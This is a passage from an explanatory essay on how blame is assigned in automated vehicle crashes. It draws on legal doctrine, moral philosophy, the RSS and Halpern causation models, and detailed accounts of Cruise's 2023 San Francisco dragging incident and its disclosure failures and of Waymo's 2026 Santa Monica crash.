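Other courts had similar doubts. In *Knapp v. Stanford*, a Mississippi jury heard the emergency instruction even though the plaintiff testified that, seconds before the crash, the driver had spoken of doing 90 or 95 mph. Mississippi's Supreme Court abandoned the instruction in that 1980 case. New Hampshire's highest court went further with a related instruction, holding in *Gagnon v. Crane* that a judge who tells jurors about "unavoidable accident" commits an error serious enough to overturn the verdict.

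The doctrine also fits software badly, because it excuses people who had no time to deliberate, and a car's programmers did have time. In *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, Goodall (2014) points out that a human driver decides how to crash in the moment, whereas the logic behind an automated car's decision was written months or years earlier. The car beside the vans had only half a second, but the people who chose its speed had as long as they wanted. They could hardly plead that they had been rushed, though they could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the hazard.

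### Dilemmas that follow from an earlier wrong

Thomas Aquinas drew a similar line in his thirteenth-century *Summa Theologiae*. He considered a man who does his duty only to win admiration. The man sins if he acts from that motive, and he also sins if he neglects the duty. Aquinas denied that he is really trapped, because he can give up the motive. In Aquinas's terms, such a person is perplexed *secundum quid*, meaning that his dilemma depends on some fault of his own. Someone perplexed *simpliciter* would be trapped without any such fault, and Aquinas held that this does not happen.

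Alan Donagan took up the distinction in *The Theory of Morality* (1977). He argued that a person who has kept all the rules of a consistent moral system always has an option that isn't wrong, but a person who has broken one may not. Suppose a man promises one person that he will be in one city at noon, then knowingly promises another that he will be in a different city at the same time. Whatever he does, he will wrong one of them. The rules forbade him to make the second promise, so his situation doesn't show a defect in them.

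Donagan's distinction suggests testing the van case by asking whether the car would have faced this situation if its makers had done nothing wrong earlier. If driving at 20 mph past those vans was wrong, the makers created the emergency; otherwise, it was nobody's fault. Aquinas's man can drop his fault at any time, whereas the car can no longer undo its speed by the time the child appears.

Ruth Barcan Marcus, whose argument about conflicting duties came up in Molly's case, denied that every dilemma results from an earlier wrong. A person can make two promises in good faith, with every reason to think both can be kept, and then find that unforeseeable events make this impossible. An automated car can also face harm through no fault of its own. Goodall describes one waiting at a red light, boxed in by other vehicles, as a distracted truck driver approaches from behind. The car did nothing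 wrong by stopping there, and it can't get out of the way.

Thomas Hill raised a different objection in "Moral Dilemmas, Gaps, and Residues" (1996). People are imperfect, he argued, and morality ought to guide those who have already done wrong as well as those who haven't. In the child's case, the car may have been going too fast, but it must still brake as hard as it can, because braking cuts the impact from 20 mph to 15. Uber's software also failed by this standard, since it did not brake hard once it judged the crash in Tempe unavoidable. A system's earlier fault and its conduct in the emergency are separate matters, and good conduct at one stage does not make up for bad conduct at the other.

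### When a collision becomes inevitable

Roboticists study motion rather than fault. *Inevitable collision states*, by Fraichard and Asama, introduced the idea of a state in which no path avoids a crash, given how the robot and the obstacles around it can move. A textbook section by LaValle, *The region of inevitable collision*, gives the example of a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h towards a large wall two metres away. The set of such states is much larger at higher speeds, so slowing down beside the vans gives the car more ways to avoid a crash.

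A car on public roads can't avoid every inevitable collision state. Goodall (2014) explains in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* that engineers can only make these states less likely. In *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments*, Althoff, Althoff and colleagues note that a robot that avoids every possible one in a crowd has to stop and wait too often, so they propose accepting a certain probability of collision instead. A car that enters an inevitable collision state has therefore not necessarily done anything wrong.

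The calculation is easier after a crash, because investigators know how everyone moved. *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data* (2024) describes a method that takes the recorded paths of the other vehicles as fixed and searches for an evasive path that the automated car could still have taken. When no such path is left, the car has passed the point of no return.

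Like the stopping-distance formula, this kind of analysis takes the car's speed as given. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) tests how driving models react to hazards inserted in their path. It counts a collision as unavoidable if the car, starting from its measured speed, could not prevent it by braking at any constant rate up to 8 metres per second squared. When models had only half a second's warning, the collision was unavoidable in 22 per cent of the samples from one dataset and 28 per cent from another. With more warning, none were unavoidable. The definition suits a test of reactions, but a company that used it after a real crash would never have to explain how fast its car was going.

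### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Engineers at Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems, tried to express the legal duty of care mathematically in a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) accept that no car can guarantee that nobody will hit it. They aim for a car that never causes a crash and compensates for the reasonable mistakes of others.

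The simplest case is one car following another. RSS defines the safe distance by a worst case: the front car suddenly brakes hard, while the rear car speeds up for a moment before it responds and then brakes less hard. The minimum safe distance is

d = v₁ρ + aρ²/2 + (v₁ + aρ)²/2b₁ − v₂²/2b₂

Here v₁ is the rear car's speed and v₂ is the front car's. The rear car's response time is ρ, and a is the most it may accelerate during that time. It must then brake at a rate of at least b₁, while b₂ is the hardest braking by the front car that it must allow for. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last is the distance the front car covers. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

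The situation becomes dangerous once the gap is smaller than d. The paper calls this moment the danger threshold, and in places the *blame time*. From then on, each car must make a *proper response*. The rear car must start braking at b₁ or harder within its response time, and the front car must not brake harder than b₂. A car that breaks these constraints is responsible for any crash that follows. A driver who can avoid a crash that someone else is causing, without causing another, must also do so. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no collisions occur if every road user follows the rules.

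Blame therefore usually starts before the collision becomes unavoidable. A car that enters a dangerous situation can still escape by responding properly, and if it doesn't, it is no excuse that it could not have avoided the collision in the last half second. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018), a formal study of RSS, notes that delays can make blame start at different moments for the two cars.

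The verdict also depends on the values chosen for the formula. Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s (about 45 mph), 24 metres apart. Let ρ be 0.5 seconds, a be 2 m/s² and b₁ be 5 m/s². The front car then brakes at 8 m/s², and the rear car runs into it.

| Hardest braking assumed for the front car (b₂) | Safe distance | Status of the 24-metre gap | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 29 metres | Dangerous | The rear car, which should already have been braking |
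| 6 m/s² | 21 metres | Safe | The front car, which braked harder than the rules allow |

The crash is the same in both rows. The paper acknowledges that a high value of b₂ covers more real situations but makes cars keep very long gaps, and that at the extreme a car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still. It proposes that regulators set the values. That would be an advantage over leaving the standard to a jury, since everyone would know it before the crash. But if a company picks its own values, a finding that its car "responded properly" means little until outsiders know the values and who chose them.

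Hidden pedestrians raise the same difficulty. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues address the driver's excuse "but I couldn't see him" and the usual reply that the driver should have been more careful. Their rule requires a car to allow for road users in places it can't see, except in situations that count as unreasonable, such as a hidden person moving faster than a set limit. If the limit for hidden pedestrians is a walking pace and the child behind the van was running, the car may assume that she isn't there, and 20 mph is acceptable. If the limit is a child's running speed, the car had to slow down for her before it could detect her. An Arizona jury, told that drivers may have to anticipate children, could easily reject the walking-pace limit.

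RSS can also leave nobody responsible for a crash. In an example from the paper, a car follows another at a safe distance, and the one in front swerves at the last moment around a stopped vehicle. The follower can't swerve and hits the stopped vehicle. The follower was entitled to assume that the driver ahead was keeping a safe distance from anything in front. The driver who swerved behaved badly but was not part of the collision. According to the paper, it is unclear whom to blame.

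### How far back the search for a cause may go

Every cause has earlier causes. The car passed the vans at 20 mph because engineers had chosen that speed, partly based on how the software had performed after training. Other people had put the car into service in that town, and a dispatch program had sent it down that street. If any of this had been different, the car might not have hit the child. If all these causes count equally, every emergency is self-created and the term is useless.

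In *Responsibility and Blame*, the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern propose a formal measure of responsibility. They model an event as a set of variables, with equations for how they depend on one another. Roughly, a factor is a cause of a harm if changing it would have prevented the harm, either as things stood or after some other changes. Its *degree of responsibility* is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before changing that factor would prevent the harm. If a candidate wins a vote by 6 to 5, each supporter has a degree of 1, because any one of them could have reversed the result. At 11 to 0, five others would have to switch first, so each supporter has a degree of one sixth.

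In the van example, the car's speed has a degree of 1, since slowing to 14.6 mph would have been enough by itself. The 0.3-second delay has a degree of one half, because removing it would have helped only after one other change, such as slowing from 20 mph to 18. A company that responds to the crash by promising faster reactions would be addressing the lesser cause.

These results depend on which variables go into the model. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, notes that a model with no variable for smoking cannot show that smoking causes lung cancer. Likewise, a reconstruction that begins when the child appears, with the speed fixed, cannot show that the speed was a cause. Halpern regards this dependence as a strength because it shifts the argument to the proper question of which model describes the world better.

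Halpern adds a ranking of situations by how normal they are, to keep the list of causes from growing without end. A factor counts as a cause only if the alternative in which the harm does not happen is at least as normal as what did happen. In his example, a hospital has 100 doctors, and the one assigned to a patient forgets to treat him. The other 99 do not treat him either, but doctors normally treat only their own patients, so only the assigned doctor's omission is a cause.

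The same ranking helps to sort the earlier choices in the van case:

- **Speed** is a cause if careful drivers normally slow down beside parked vans on such a street.
- **Route** drops out if the car took its usual way, because a detour would have been less normal. It comes back in if the company's practice was to avoid that street when school finished.
- **Training** is a cause if developers normally include children who run out from behind vehicles and this developer did not.
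- **Deployment** is a precondition of every crash the car will ever have. It becomes a cause if the company put the car into service despite failed tests with hidden pedestrians, since companies are supposed to fix such failures first.

Halpern admits that this gives the modeller a great deal of freedom. A modeller can clear almost any factor of blame by choosing a suitable ranking, much as a company could clear its car by choosing convenient values for RSS. He suggests taking the ranking from sources outside the model, such as statistics, accepted conventions and law. For example, if a seat belt meets the legal standard but breaks under extreme force, people blame the circumstances of the accident, not the belt. This works less well for new technology. If there are few settled rules for how a driverless car should pass parked vans, the company's own practices can define what is normal.

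The search can also stop at a later event. Suppose one person carelessly spills petrol and another throws a cigarette into it. The law traditionally treats the spill as a cause of the fire if the second person was merely careless, but not if they acted maliciously. A very improbable later event can also keep an earlier act from counting as a cause. A child running into the road is neither malicious nor very improbable, so her run would not keep the choice of speed from counting as a cause.

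Blame also depends on what people knew. Chockler and Halpern define a person's *degree of blame* as their degree of responsibility averaged over the situations they thought possible, weighted by how likely each one seemed. A doctor whose drug kills a patient with high blood pressure may be fully responsible for the death but have a degree of blame of zero, if the doctor had no idea that the drug was dangerous for such patients. A lawyer could reply that the doctor should have known. Applying the same formula to that knowledge gives a high degree of blame.

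Suppose the engineers believed that a child would run out fatally close on one in 100,000 passes beside such vans. Under this definition, the degree of blame for a single trip at 20 mph is 0.00001. But the engineers set the speed for a whole fleet. If its cars make 100,000 such passes, each with the same independent risk, the probability that they hit at least one child is about 63 per cent, and the degree of blame for choosing that speed is 0.63. A human driver chooses a speed for one trip at a time, so the comparison with a careful human can make a fleet-wide decision seem less blameworthy than it is.

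These numbers are not enough to determine whether anyone acted wrongly, because Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives a person had, both of which matter morally. A fleet that drives past every parked van at 8 mph would hit fewer children, but it would also delay ambulances and buses.

The calculation also requires evidence that crash logs don't contain. Halpern says that corporations often try to hide what they knew, and when, by deleting emails and failing to preserve documents. In the case of the child behind the van, the most useful document might be a risk estimate from before the crash, showing how often the company expected children to run out and why it chose 20 mph anyway.

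## San Francisco, 2023: a pedestrian thrown in front of a Cruise robotaxi

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing 5th Street in San Francisco when a Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi also hit her and stopped. A moment later it drove on about 20 feet (6 metres) with her trapped underneath. She survived with severe injuries. The Nissan's driver fled.

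The robotaxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), and had no passengers or human supervisor on board. Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine what Cruise had told officials, and Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to examine the crash. Cruise (2024) released both reports in a filing with a California regulator. Philip Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, then merged the reports' timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* and drew harsher conclusions.

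The woman suffered two harms. The robotaxi may have had no way to avoid hitting her, but it could have avoided the second harm by staying where it was once it had stopped. For three weeks, Cruise's public statements covered only the first harm.

### The first strike

The robotaxi and the Nissan waited side by side at a red light. When it turned green, both accelerated towards a crosswalk on the far side of the junction. The woman entered that crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal. The times below count back from the moment the robotaxi hit her.

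| Seconds before impact | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| 38.3 | The robotaxi starts tracking the woman | Slowing for the red light |
| 7.9 | She enters the far crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| 5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | 13.5 mph |
| 4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane, short of the oncoming traffic | 15 mph |
| 2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
| 2.0 | The robotaxi loses track of her and afterwards detects her only intermittently | About 17.6 mph |
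| 0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 6.5 metres ahead | 18.4 mph |
| 0.25 | The robotaxi commands braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her | 18.6 mph |

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. Drivers typically take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and stopping from the robotaxi's speed takes another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds. The total is at least 3.1 seconds, but only 2.9 passed between the two impacts.

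Adding the full braking time makes the deadline look earlier than it was, as it did in the NTSB's estimate for Tempe. Exponent calculated separately that braking could begin as late as 0.78 seconds before impact and still prevent contact. A driver who responded to the first collision in 2 seconds would have braked 0.9 seconds before impact, in time to avoid hitting her. One who took 2.5 seconds would have hit her at a lower speed. The conclusion therefore holds for a typical driver but not for the quickest.

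A machine can react faster, and Exponent calculated that the robotaxi would have avoided her completely if it had commanded braking 0.78 seconds before impact, the moment she landed in its lane. To avoid her by reacting to her landing, a system would have needed to process its sensor data in no time. The robotaxi took about half a second. With brakes that slow the car by 7 metres per second every second, a system that took 0.2 seconds would still have hit her at about 11 mph.

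By Exponent's own figures, when the Nissan hit the woman, the robotaxi was about 23 metres from the point of impact and needed less than 7 to stop. It had about two seconds to spare, and its cameras had captured the first collision. Exponent's summary is more lenient than these figures, stating that the robotaxi's collision with her "may not have been avoidable" even if it had reacted at that moment.

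A third standard concerns the robotaxi's speed before anyone was hurt. The robotaxi accelerated the whole time the woman was in its lane because its software predicted, correctly, that she would be out of the lane before it arrived. Koopman thinks this may have broken a California law that requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or take any other action needed to keep the pedestrian safe. Cruise could argue that no other action was needed while she was walking out of the robotaxi's path.

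That answer is weaker for the seconds after she stopped in the next lane. By then, the paths the software predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but the part that planned the robotaxi's route did not account for the possibility that the two might collide. If the robotaxi had stayed at 15 mph from then on, the reported speeds imply that it would have been about 10 metres away when she landed. It could then have stopped in time, even with its half-second delay.

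California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, asked about anticipation at its first meeting with Cruise. Two Cruise executives afterwards dismissed the idea as an "insane hypothetical", according to the software engineer Dan Luu's notes on the Quinn Emanuel report. Nobody could have predicted where the Nissan would throw her, but a driver doesn't need to predict that to ease off the accelerator beside a pedestrian stranded in traffic. Exponent itself listed the robotaxi's lack of anticipation as a contributing factor. A typical human therefore probably couldn't have avoided the crash, nor could any real machine that waited until she landed, but a car that had stopped accelerating four seconds earlier probably could have.

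Koopman objects that Exponent switches between these standards. It judges the car's acceleration through the crosswalk by what a machine can predict with confidence, but the late braking by what a human driver could have managed. If a company can choose a different standard for each step, it will rarely find its car at fault.

### The dragging

The robotaxi's left front wheel ran over the woman about a quarter of a second after impact. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after impact, stayed still for about a twentieth of a second, then started moving again.

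The robotaxi's software had to classify the collision before choosing a response. It worked out where on the car the impact had occurred from the last recorded position of the object it hit. The pedestrian was so close by then that the laser sensors could detect only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact, although the front bumper had hit her.

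After a frontal collision with a person, the robotaxi would have made an emergency stop and stayed there. After a side impact like this one, it was programmed to pull over into the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but Cruise's digital map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software rejected the position and the car moved on to find another.

The robotaxi dragged her at up to 7.7 mph. It could have continued for 100 feet, but one of its wheels was turning at a different speed from the others because her body was in the way. The software treated the mismatch as a vehicle fault and stopped the car 8.8 seconds after impact. A camera on the left side had her feet and lower legs in view throughout. The software detected the legs briefly but never classified or tracked them.

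Exponent found that an attentive human would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking. Driving on was not a forced choice, because the robotaxi could have stayed still without causing harm. The Nissan's driver had created the emergency, but it was over once the robotaxi stopped. The later harm came from Cruise's software, its map and its decision to let a car move after a collision without human approval.

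The robotaxi was trying to reach what engineers call a *minimal risk condition*. California defines this as a low-risk condition that an automated vehicle enters on its own when its driving system fails or a human doesn't take over after a request. In practice it usually means stopping somewhere out of traffic. Koopman points out that, despite the name, the engineering standard behind the term requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, which need not be the least dangerous option. Pulling over makes sense after a sensor failure on a busy road, but with a person under the car it was more dangerous than staying still.

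Koopman suspects that earlier criticism of Cruise's cars, which had repeatedly stalled and blocked streets in San Francisco, influenced the design. A remote operator in Arizona was connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, when it was already dragging the pedestrian. Koopman would have required the car to wait for the operator's approval. He also argues that a safety driver on board could have prevented the dragging, and that Cruise had removed its safety drivers too early. The Tempe crash shows that safety drivers can fail, but a driver in this car would only have had to react to a bump under the wheels.

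### What Cruise knew by the next morning

The first news reports and a statement from the San Francisco Fire Department blamed the robotaxi and left out the Nissan. Cruise had a 14-second video showing that the Nissan had hit the woman first, and executives spent the night trying to correct the story. They showed journalists a slowed-down version that ended before the robotaxi dragged her. They also told reporters that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian".

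Quinn Emanuel found that the communications staff did not know that statement was false when they wrote it. But some people working for Cruise already had reason to doubt it. A contractor at the scene had photographed a trail of blood, and remote operators later recalled hearing bumps and seeing the car pull over. Nobody at headquarters asked the operators about it until more than a week later. Apart from the contractor's material, Quinn Emanuel found no conclusive evidence that any Cruise "employee" knew of the dragging that night. Koopman warns that this wording is easy to misread because the remote operators were contractors too.

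At 3:45 a.m. on 3 October, Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, posted on an internal channel that the car had moved again after stopping. When asked whether the woman was underneath at the time, he replied that he believed so. More than 100 people attended a 6 a.m. meeting where this was discussed. At 6:28, staff received a full 45-second video that showed the dragging. It had been ready since 2:14, but no one had been notified.

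Senior leaders met at 6:45 and decided not to correct the public statement. According to one participant, they reasoned that Cruise would lose credibility by editing it. Staff kept giving reporters the "complete stop" line into the afternoon, and outlets including CNBC and ABC News published versions of it. The head of communications later wrote that Cruise had "no obligation to share anything with the press". A company that stays silent may have no such obligation, but Cruise was still giving reporters a statement it knew was wrong.

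### What officials learned

Cruise contacted officials within about three hours of the crash. It planned to play the full video at the briefings on 3 October and wait for questions. The table below covers those briefings. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is the federal regulator of vehicle safety, and the California Public Utilities Commission licenses paid rides.

| Time | Audience | What they saw | Was the dragging discussed? |
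|---|---|---|---|
| 10:05 a.m. | The mayor's transport adviser | The full video, with connection problems | No |
| 10:30 a.m. | NHTSA | A video that kept freezing or going blank | No |
| 11:30 a.m. | The DMV and the highway patrol | Most Cruise staff recall the full video, with glitches; the DMV recalls one that ended at the first stop | No |
| 12:30 p.m. | The Public Utilities Commission, by phone | No video; the two sides disagree about whether Cruise offered one | No |
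| 3:30 p.m. | The city's transport agency, police and fire department | The full video, several times, without problems | Yes, after officials asked |

At the last of these meetings, the officials noticed at once that the car moved with the woman underneath. Two of the four Cruise employees present were also watching the full video for the first time, and one described the movement as a "jolt of lightning". So people could see the dragging when the video played properly. When officials at the earlier meetings asked nothing, it was therefore most likely because they had not seen it.

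At a meeting before the NHTSA briefing, a Cruise deputy general counsel called the car's second movement the "biggest issue", according to meeting notes. NHTSA had also asked in advance whether the system or its remote staff could tell that someone was trapped. Cruise's staff prepared an answer about the movement but marked it "[Not discussed]" after the briefing. According to Luu, the same lawyer wrote to a colleague after the DMV briefing that "no regulator has really clued in that we moved".

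Cruise sent NHTSA the full video at 1:40 that afternoon. An hour later it filed the first of three written reports due under a federal order. The order required a description of events before, during and after the crash. Cruise's report described the Nissan, the braking and the contact with the woman, but left out the dragging. A paralegal who did not know about the dragging had written the draft, and the deputy general counsel, who did know, approved it. Other staff changed "launching" to "deflecting" and added that the woman had passed "completely" through the robotaxi's lane.

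For the ten-day report, the same paralegal asked colleagues whether there was any news about the incident or the woman. One replied that there was none, referring only to her medical condition. The paralegal thought the answer covered the incident too and filed a report stating that there were no updates. Cruise mentioned the dragging only in its third report, in early November, after GM had urged it to.

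The public learned about the dragging from a local politician rather than from Cruise. On 6 October, Forbes quoted the politician as saying the car had dragged the woman 20 feet. Cruise declined to comment because it did not want another round of news stories.

The DMV asked for complete footage on 10 October. Three days later, Cruise showed it a nine-minute compilation that left out footage from the low front cameras, which had the clearest view of the dragging. Officials objected that this was not the video they had seen before, and Cruise uploaded the 45-second version the same day. By 16 October, DMV officials were accusing the company of misleading them.

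The Public Utilities Commission received the full video on 19 October, the deadline it had set. In the accompanying written answer, Cruise said the car had pulled out of its lane to reach a minimal risk condition. Anyone who read only that explanation would have thought the move was a sensible precaution. Cruise finally described the dragging in a blog post on 24 October, the day the DMV suspended the company's permit.

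### Two readings of the silence

Quinn Emanuel blamed "poor leadership, mistakes in judgment, lack of coordination" and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It criticised Cruise for relying on a video without explaining it, but found no proof that anyone had set out to mislead officials. Its best argument is that Cruise gave NHTSA the full video within hours and discussed the dragging with the city the same afternoon. A company planning to hide the dragging from the DMV would hardly have revealed it to other agencies that might pass it on. The DMV did learn of it from another agency.

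The faulty connection, which was Wood's home internet, can explain what officials failed to see on the morning of 3 October, but not the two written reports, the false line to reporters, or the failure to phone the DMV that afternoon to explain what had happened. Quinn Emanuel also found some evidence, largely second-hand, that two senior employees were relieved that the DMV had not noticed the dragging. The firm argued that relief afterwards does not prove an earlier plan, which is fair, but anyone who was relieved also knew that the DMV misunderstood what had happened.

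Koopman accepts that Cruise had a cultural problem but thinks the law firm's remit was too narrow. Better communication would not have fixed a car that lost track of a person just after another vehicle hit her, or one that moved again without human approval. He also found that staff abandoned Cruise's written plan for serious incidents as "too manually intensive". He found no sign that anyone at Cruise called the emergency services, though a bystander did. Engineers asked whether to take the fleet off the road until they had a fix, and the chief executive and chief operating officer refused.

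Koopman advises readers to assume that the Quinn Emanuel and Exponent reports present Cruise as favourably as possible. This is good advice because Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors but no regulators, and Exponent relied on data from Cruise. Koopman had to work from the same reports, with large parts of the engineering analysis blacked out, so some of his technical criticisms might change if he could read the rest.

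In his essay *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, Bryant Walker Smith, the law professor who had urged caution after the Tempe crash, observed that the law firm quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but almost nothing from GM, which was also the firm's client. Cruise had even blacked out the number of cameras on the car in the report. Smith considered Cruise's treatment of the press its clearest wrong, and concluded that the wrongdoing became intentional at some point. But he also objected to summing up the event as "a driverless car dragged a pedestrian", which leaves out the driver who hit her and fled. Cruise's first statements mentioned that driver but left out the dragging.

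No chapter of the law firm's report covers what Cruise told the injured woman. The dispute over disclosure was almost entirely about what Cruise told officials and journalists, although she had the strongest claim to an explanation.

### Penalties

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023, saying that the car's behaviour suggested others in the fleet could not respond safely to an incident involving a pedestrian, and that Cruise's omission had made it harder to assess the danger. Cruise then stopped driverless operations everywhere. In early November it recalled the software in all 950 of its cars, with an update that would have kept the robotaxi still after the first impact. The chief executive resigned, and in December the company cut 24 per cent of its workforce. In January 2024 it offered the Public Utilities Commission $75,000 to settle a separate case over what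 it had told the commission.

On 30 September 2024, NHTSA announced a $1.5 million penalty against Cruise for failing to report the crash fully (Chapman, 2024, *GM's Cruise hit with fine and consent order for crash*). Cruise maintained that it had carried out a reasonable review in good faith, according to Products Liability Law Reporter. The settlement also required Cruise to report regularly on its operations and meet with the agency every quarter (Insurance Journal, 2024, *Cruise Gets More Oversight After California Robotaxi Dragging Incident*).

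The good-faith defence became harder to maintain in November 2024, when Cruise settled a criminal charge over a false record it gave NHTSA. Cruise was charged with intending to "impede, obstruct, or influence" the agency's investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Ten months earlier, Quinn Emanuel had found no proof that Cruise intended to mislead regulators, but the law firm called that finding provisional. Cruise's admission is better evidence, although a company may also admit to a charge to avoid a trial.

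Cruise paid $500,000 under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, according to Claims Journal (2024). Prosecutors drop the charge under such an agreement if the company meets the terms, which here included sending them annual reports. Courthouse News reported that officials gave weight to Cruise's prompt internal investigation and its offer to cooperate.

The two federal penalties totaled $2 million, and both were for what Cruise had reported, not for hitting or dragging the woman. In December 2024, GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business, citing the time and money needed to expand and growing competition.

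## Santa Monica, 2026: Waymo's comparison with an attentive human driver

A driverless car run by Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet, hit a child in Santa Monica, California. Waymo told the federal regulator the same day and the public five days later. In its public statement, Waymo reported the impact speed, which Cruise had not done in its first statements about the San Francisco crash. Waymo also concluded from a simulation that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at a higher speed.

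### The crash and the statement

According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car had just dropped off a passenger outside an elementary school at about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026. It turned left and drove north along 24th Street, empty, past a queue of five vehicles at a stop sign in the opposite lane. A 9-year-old girl got out of the last vehicle in the queue and hurried across the road in front of it. The vehicle ahead of it, a Chevrolet Suburban, stood between her and the approaching car.

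The car was travelling at 17 mph. It braked, hit her near its right headlight and stopped almost at once. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries and did not need an ambulance. The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier.

A remote assistant in Michigan phoned 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. Waymo's car waited for that direction, unlike Cruise's robotaxi, which had driven off by itself with a woman underneath. Police said the girl had crossed outside a crosswalk and away from a crossing guard on duty, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*. A crossing guard also signals to drivers that children are nearby.

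Most people first heard of the crash from Waymo's statement on 28 January, according to Semafor's *Waymo strikes child in first reported human accident* (2026). In *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), Waymo said that its software detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge from behind a tall SUV, and that the car then braked from about 17 mph to under 6 before hitting her. It added that, according to its "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human "in this same situation" would have hit her at about 14 mph. The difference matters to a child because a car at 14 mph has more than five times the kinetic energy of the same car at 6.

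Waymo claimed only that its car had done better than a good human driver would have, not that the crash was unavoidable. To judge this comparison, people need to know how its model of a human driver works and what "this same situation" includes.

### How Waymo models an attentive driver

KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* links the words "peer-reviewed model" to Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* (2022). That post describes a reference driver called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict", who is sober, awake and always watching the road. Waymo acknowledges that no such person exists, because everyone looks away sometimes.

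Older models often used a fixed response time, measured from a signal such as a brake light. In real traffic it is often unclear what the signal was or when it began, and people respond faster when a situation develops faster. *Modeling road user response timing in naturalistic traffic conflicts* (Engström, Liu and colleagues, 2024) therefore measures response time from the moment the driver is surprised.

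An annotator first writes down what a driver would ordinarily expect in the scene, for instance that the car ahead will keep going. The annotator then marks two moments in the recording. T₁ is the first visible evidence that the expectation is wrong, and T₂ is the point at which the evidence is clear enough to settle the matter. The model predicts

response time = α + β(T₂ − T₁)

measured from T₁. Engström and colleagues fitted the constants α and β to recordings of real crashes and near misses. The response time includes moving the foot to the brake and the delay before the car begins to slow. When a child runs out from behind an SUV, T₂ follows T₁ closely, so the predicted response is quick.

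Engström and colleagues' published fit covers only rear-end conflicts, from a US project that recorded the everyday driving of more than 3,000 people. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues report that Waymo has since fitted response times for many other kinds of conflict. In their simulation, once the modelled driver responds, its braking builds up by 30 m/s² each second to a maximum of 8.3 m/s², which takes 0.28 seconds. The simulation also tries swerving left and right while braking, and discards any swerve that leaves the road or hits a fixed object such as a kerb.

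Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, explain that NIEON is scored on whichever of the three manoeuvres turns out best. A real driver has to pick one without knowing the outcome, so this scoring makes the modelled human harder for Waymo's software to beat.

### The test on fatal crashes in Arizona

To test the model, Scanlon and colleagues started from 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. An engineering firm reconstructed 91 of them. The researchers then replaced one of the human drivers with a simulation of Waymo's software, where the vehicle and road allowed it.

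In 39 simulations, the software had to respond to someone else's dangerous move. In three of these, another vehicle hit the software's car from behind, and the software could not have avoided it. The software prevented 20 of the remaining 36 crashes without any urgent manoeuvre, for example by slowing down early. The researchers compared it with NIEON in the other 16, which were emergencies. The software prevented 12 of these crashes and cut the risk of serious injury by 93 per cent, while NIEON prevented 10 and cut the risk by 84 per cent.

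These results support the claim that NIEON is a demanding benchmark, since it would have prevented most of the crashes that killed people. They are weaker evidence for the 14 mph figure. Both the software and NIEON avoided every pedestrian and cyclist in the 16 emergencies, and all six of NIEON's collisions involved a vehicle turning left. The test therefore produced no estimate of the speed at which an attentive human would hit a pedestrian. It also did not compare NIEON with attentive people in the same emergencies, because nobody knows how attentive the drivers in the original crashes were.

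The method has been peer reviewed. Engström and colleagues' paper appeared in a journal in 2024, and the engineering society SAE published the study by Scanlon and colleagues in April 2026, about ten weeks after the crash. Neither paper contains the Santa Monica simulation. Kusano and colleagues also say that applying NIEON to some scenarios takes expert judgment, so a reviewer who approved the method could still disagree with a particular simulation.

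### The "competent and careful" driver in UN Regulation 157

Regulators also use a reference driver. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping on motorways, and its guidance uses a model of a "competent and careful human driver" to decide which collisions such a system should be able to prevent. One scenario in the guidance is another car cutting in.

| | Waymo's NIEON | Regulation 157 (cutting in) |
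|---|---|---|
| The clock starts when | evidence first contradicts what the driver expected | the other car's centre is more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane |
| Time before braking | depends on how quickly the evidence builds | 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk, then 0.75 seconds |
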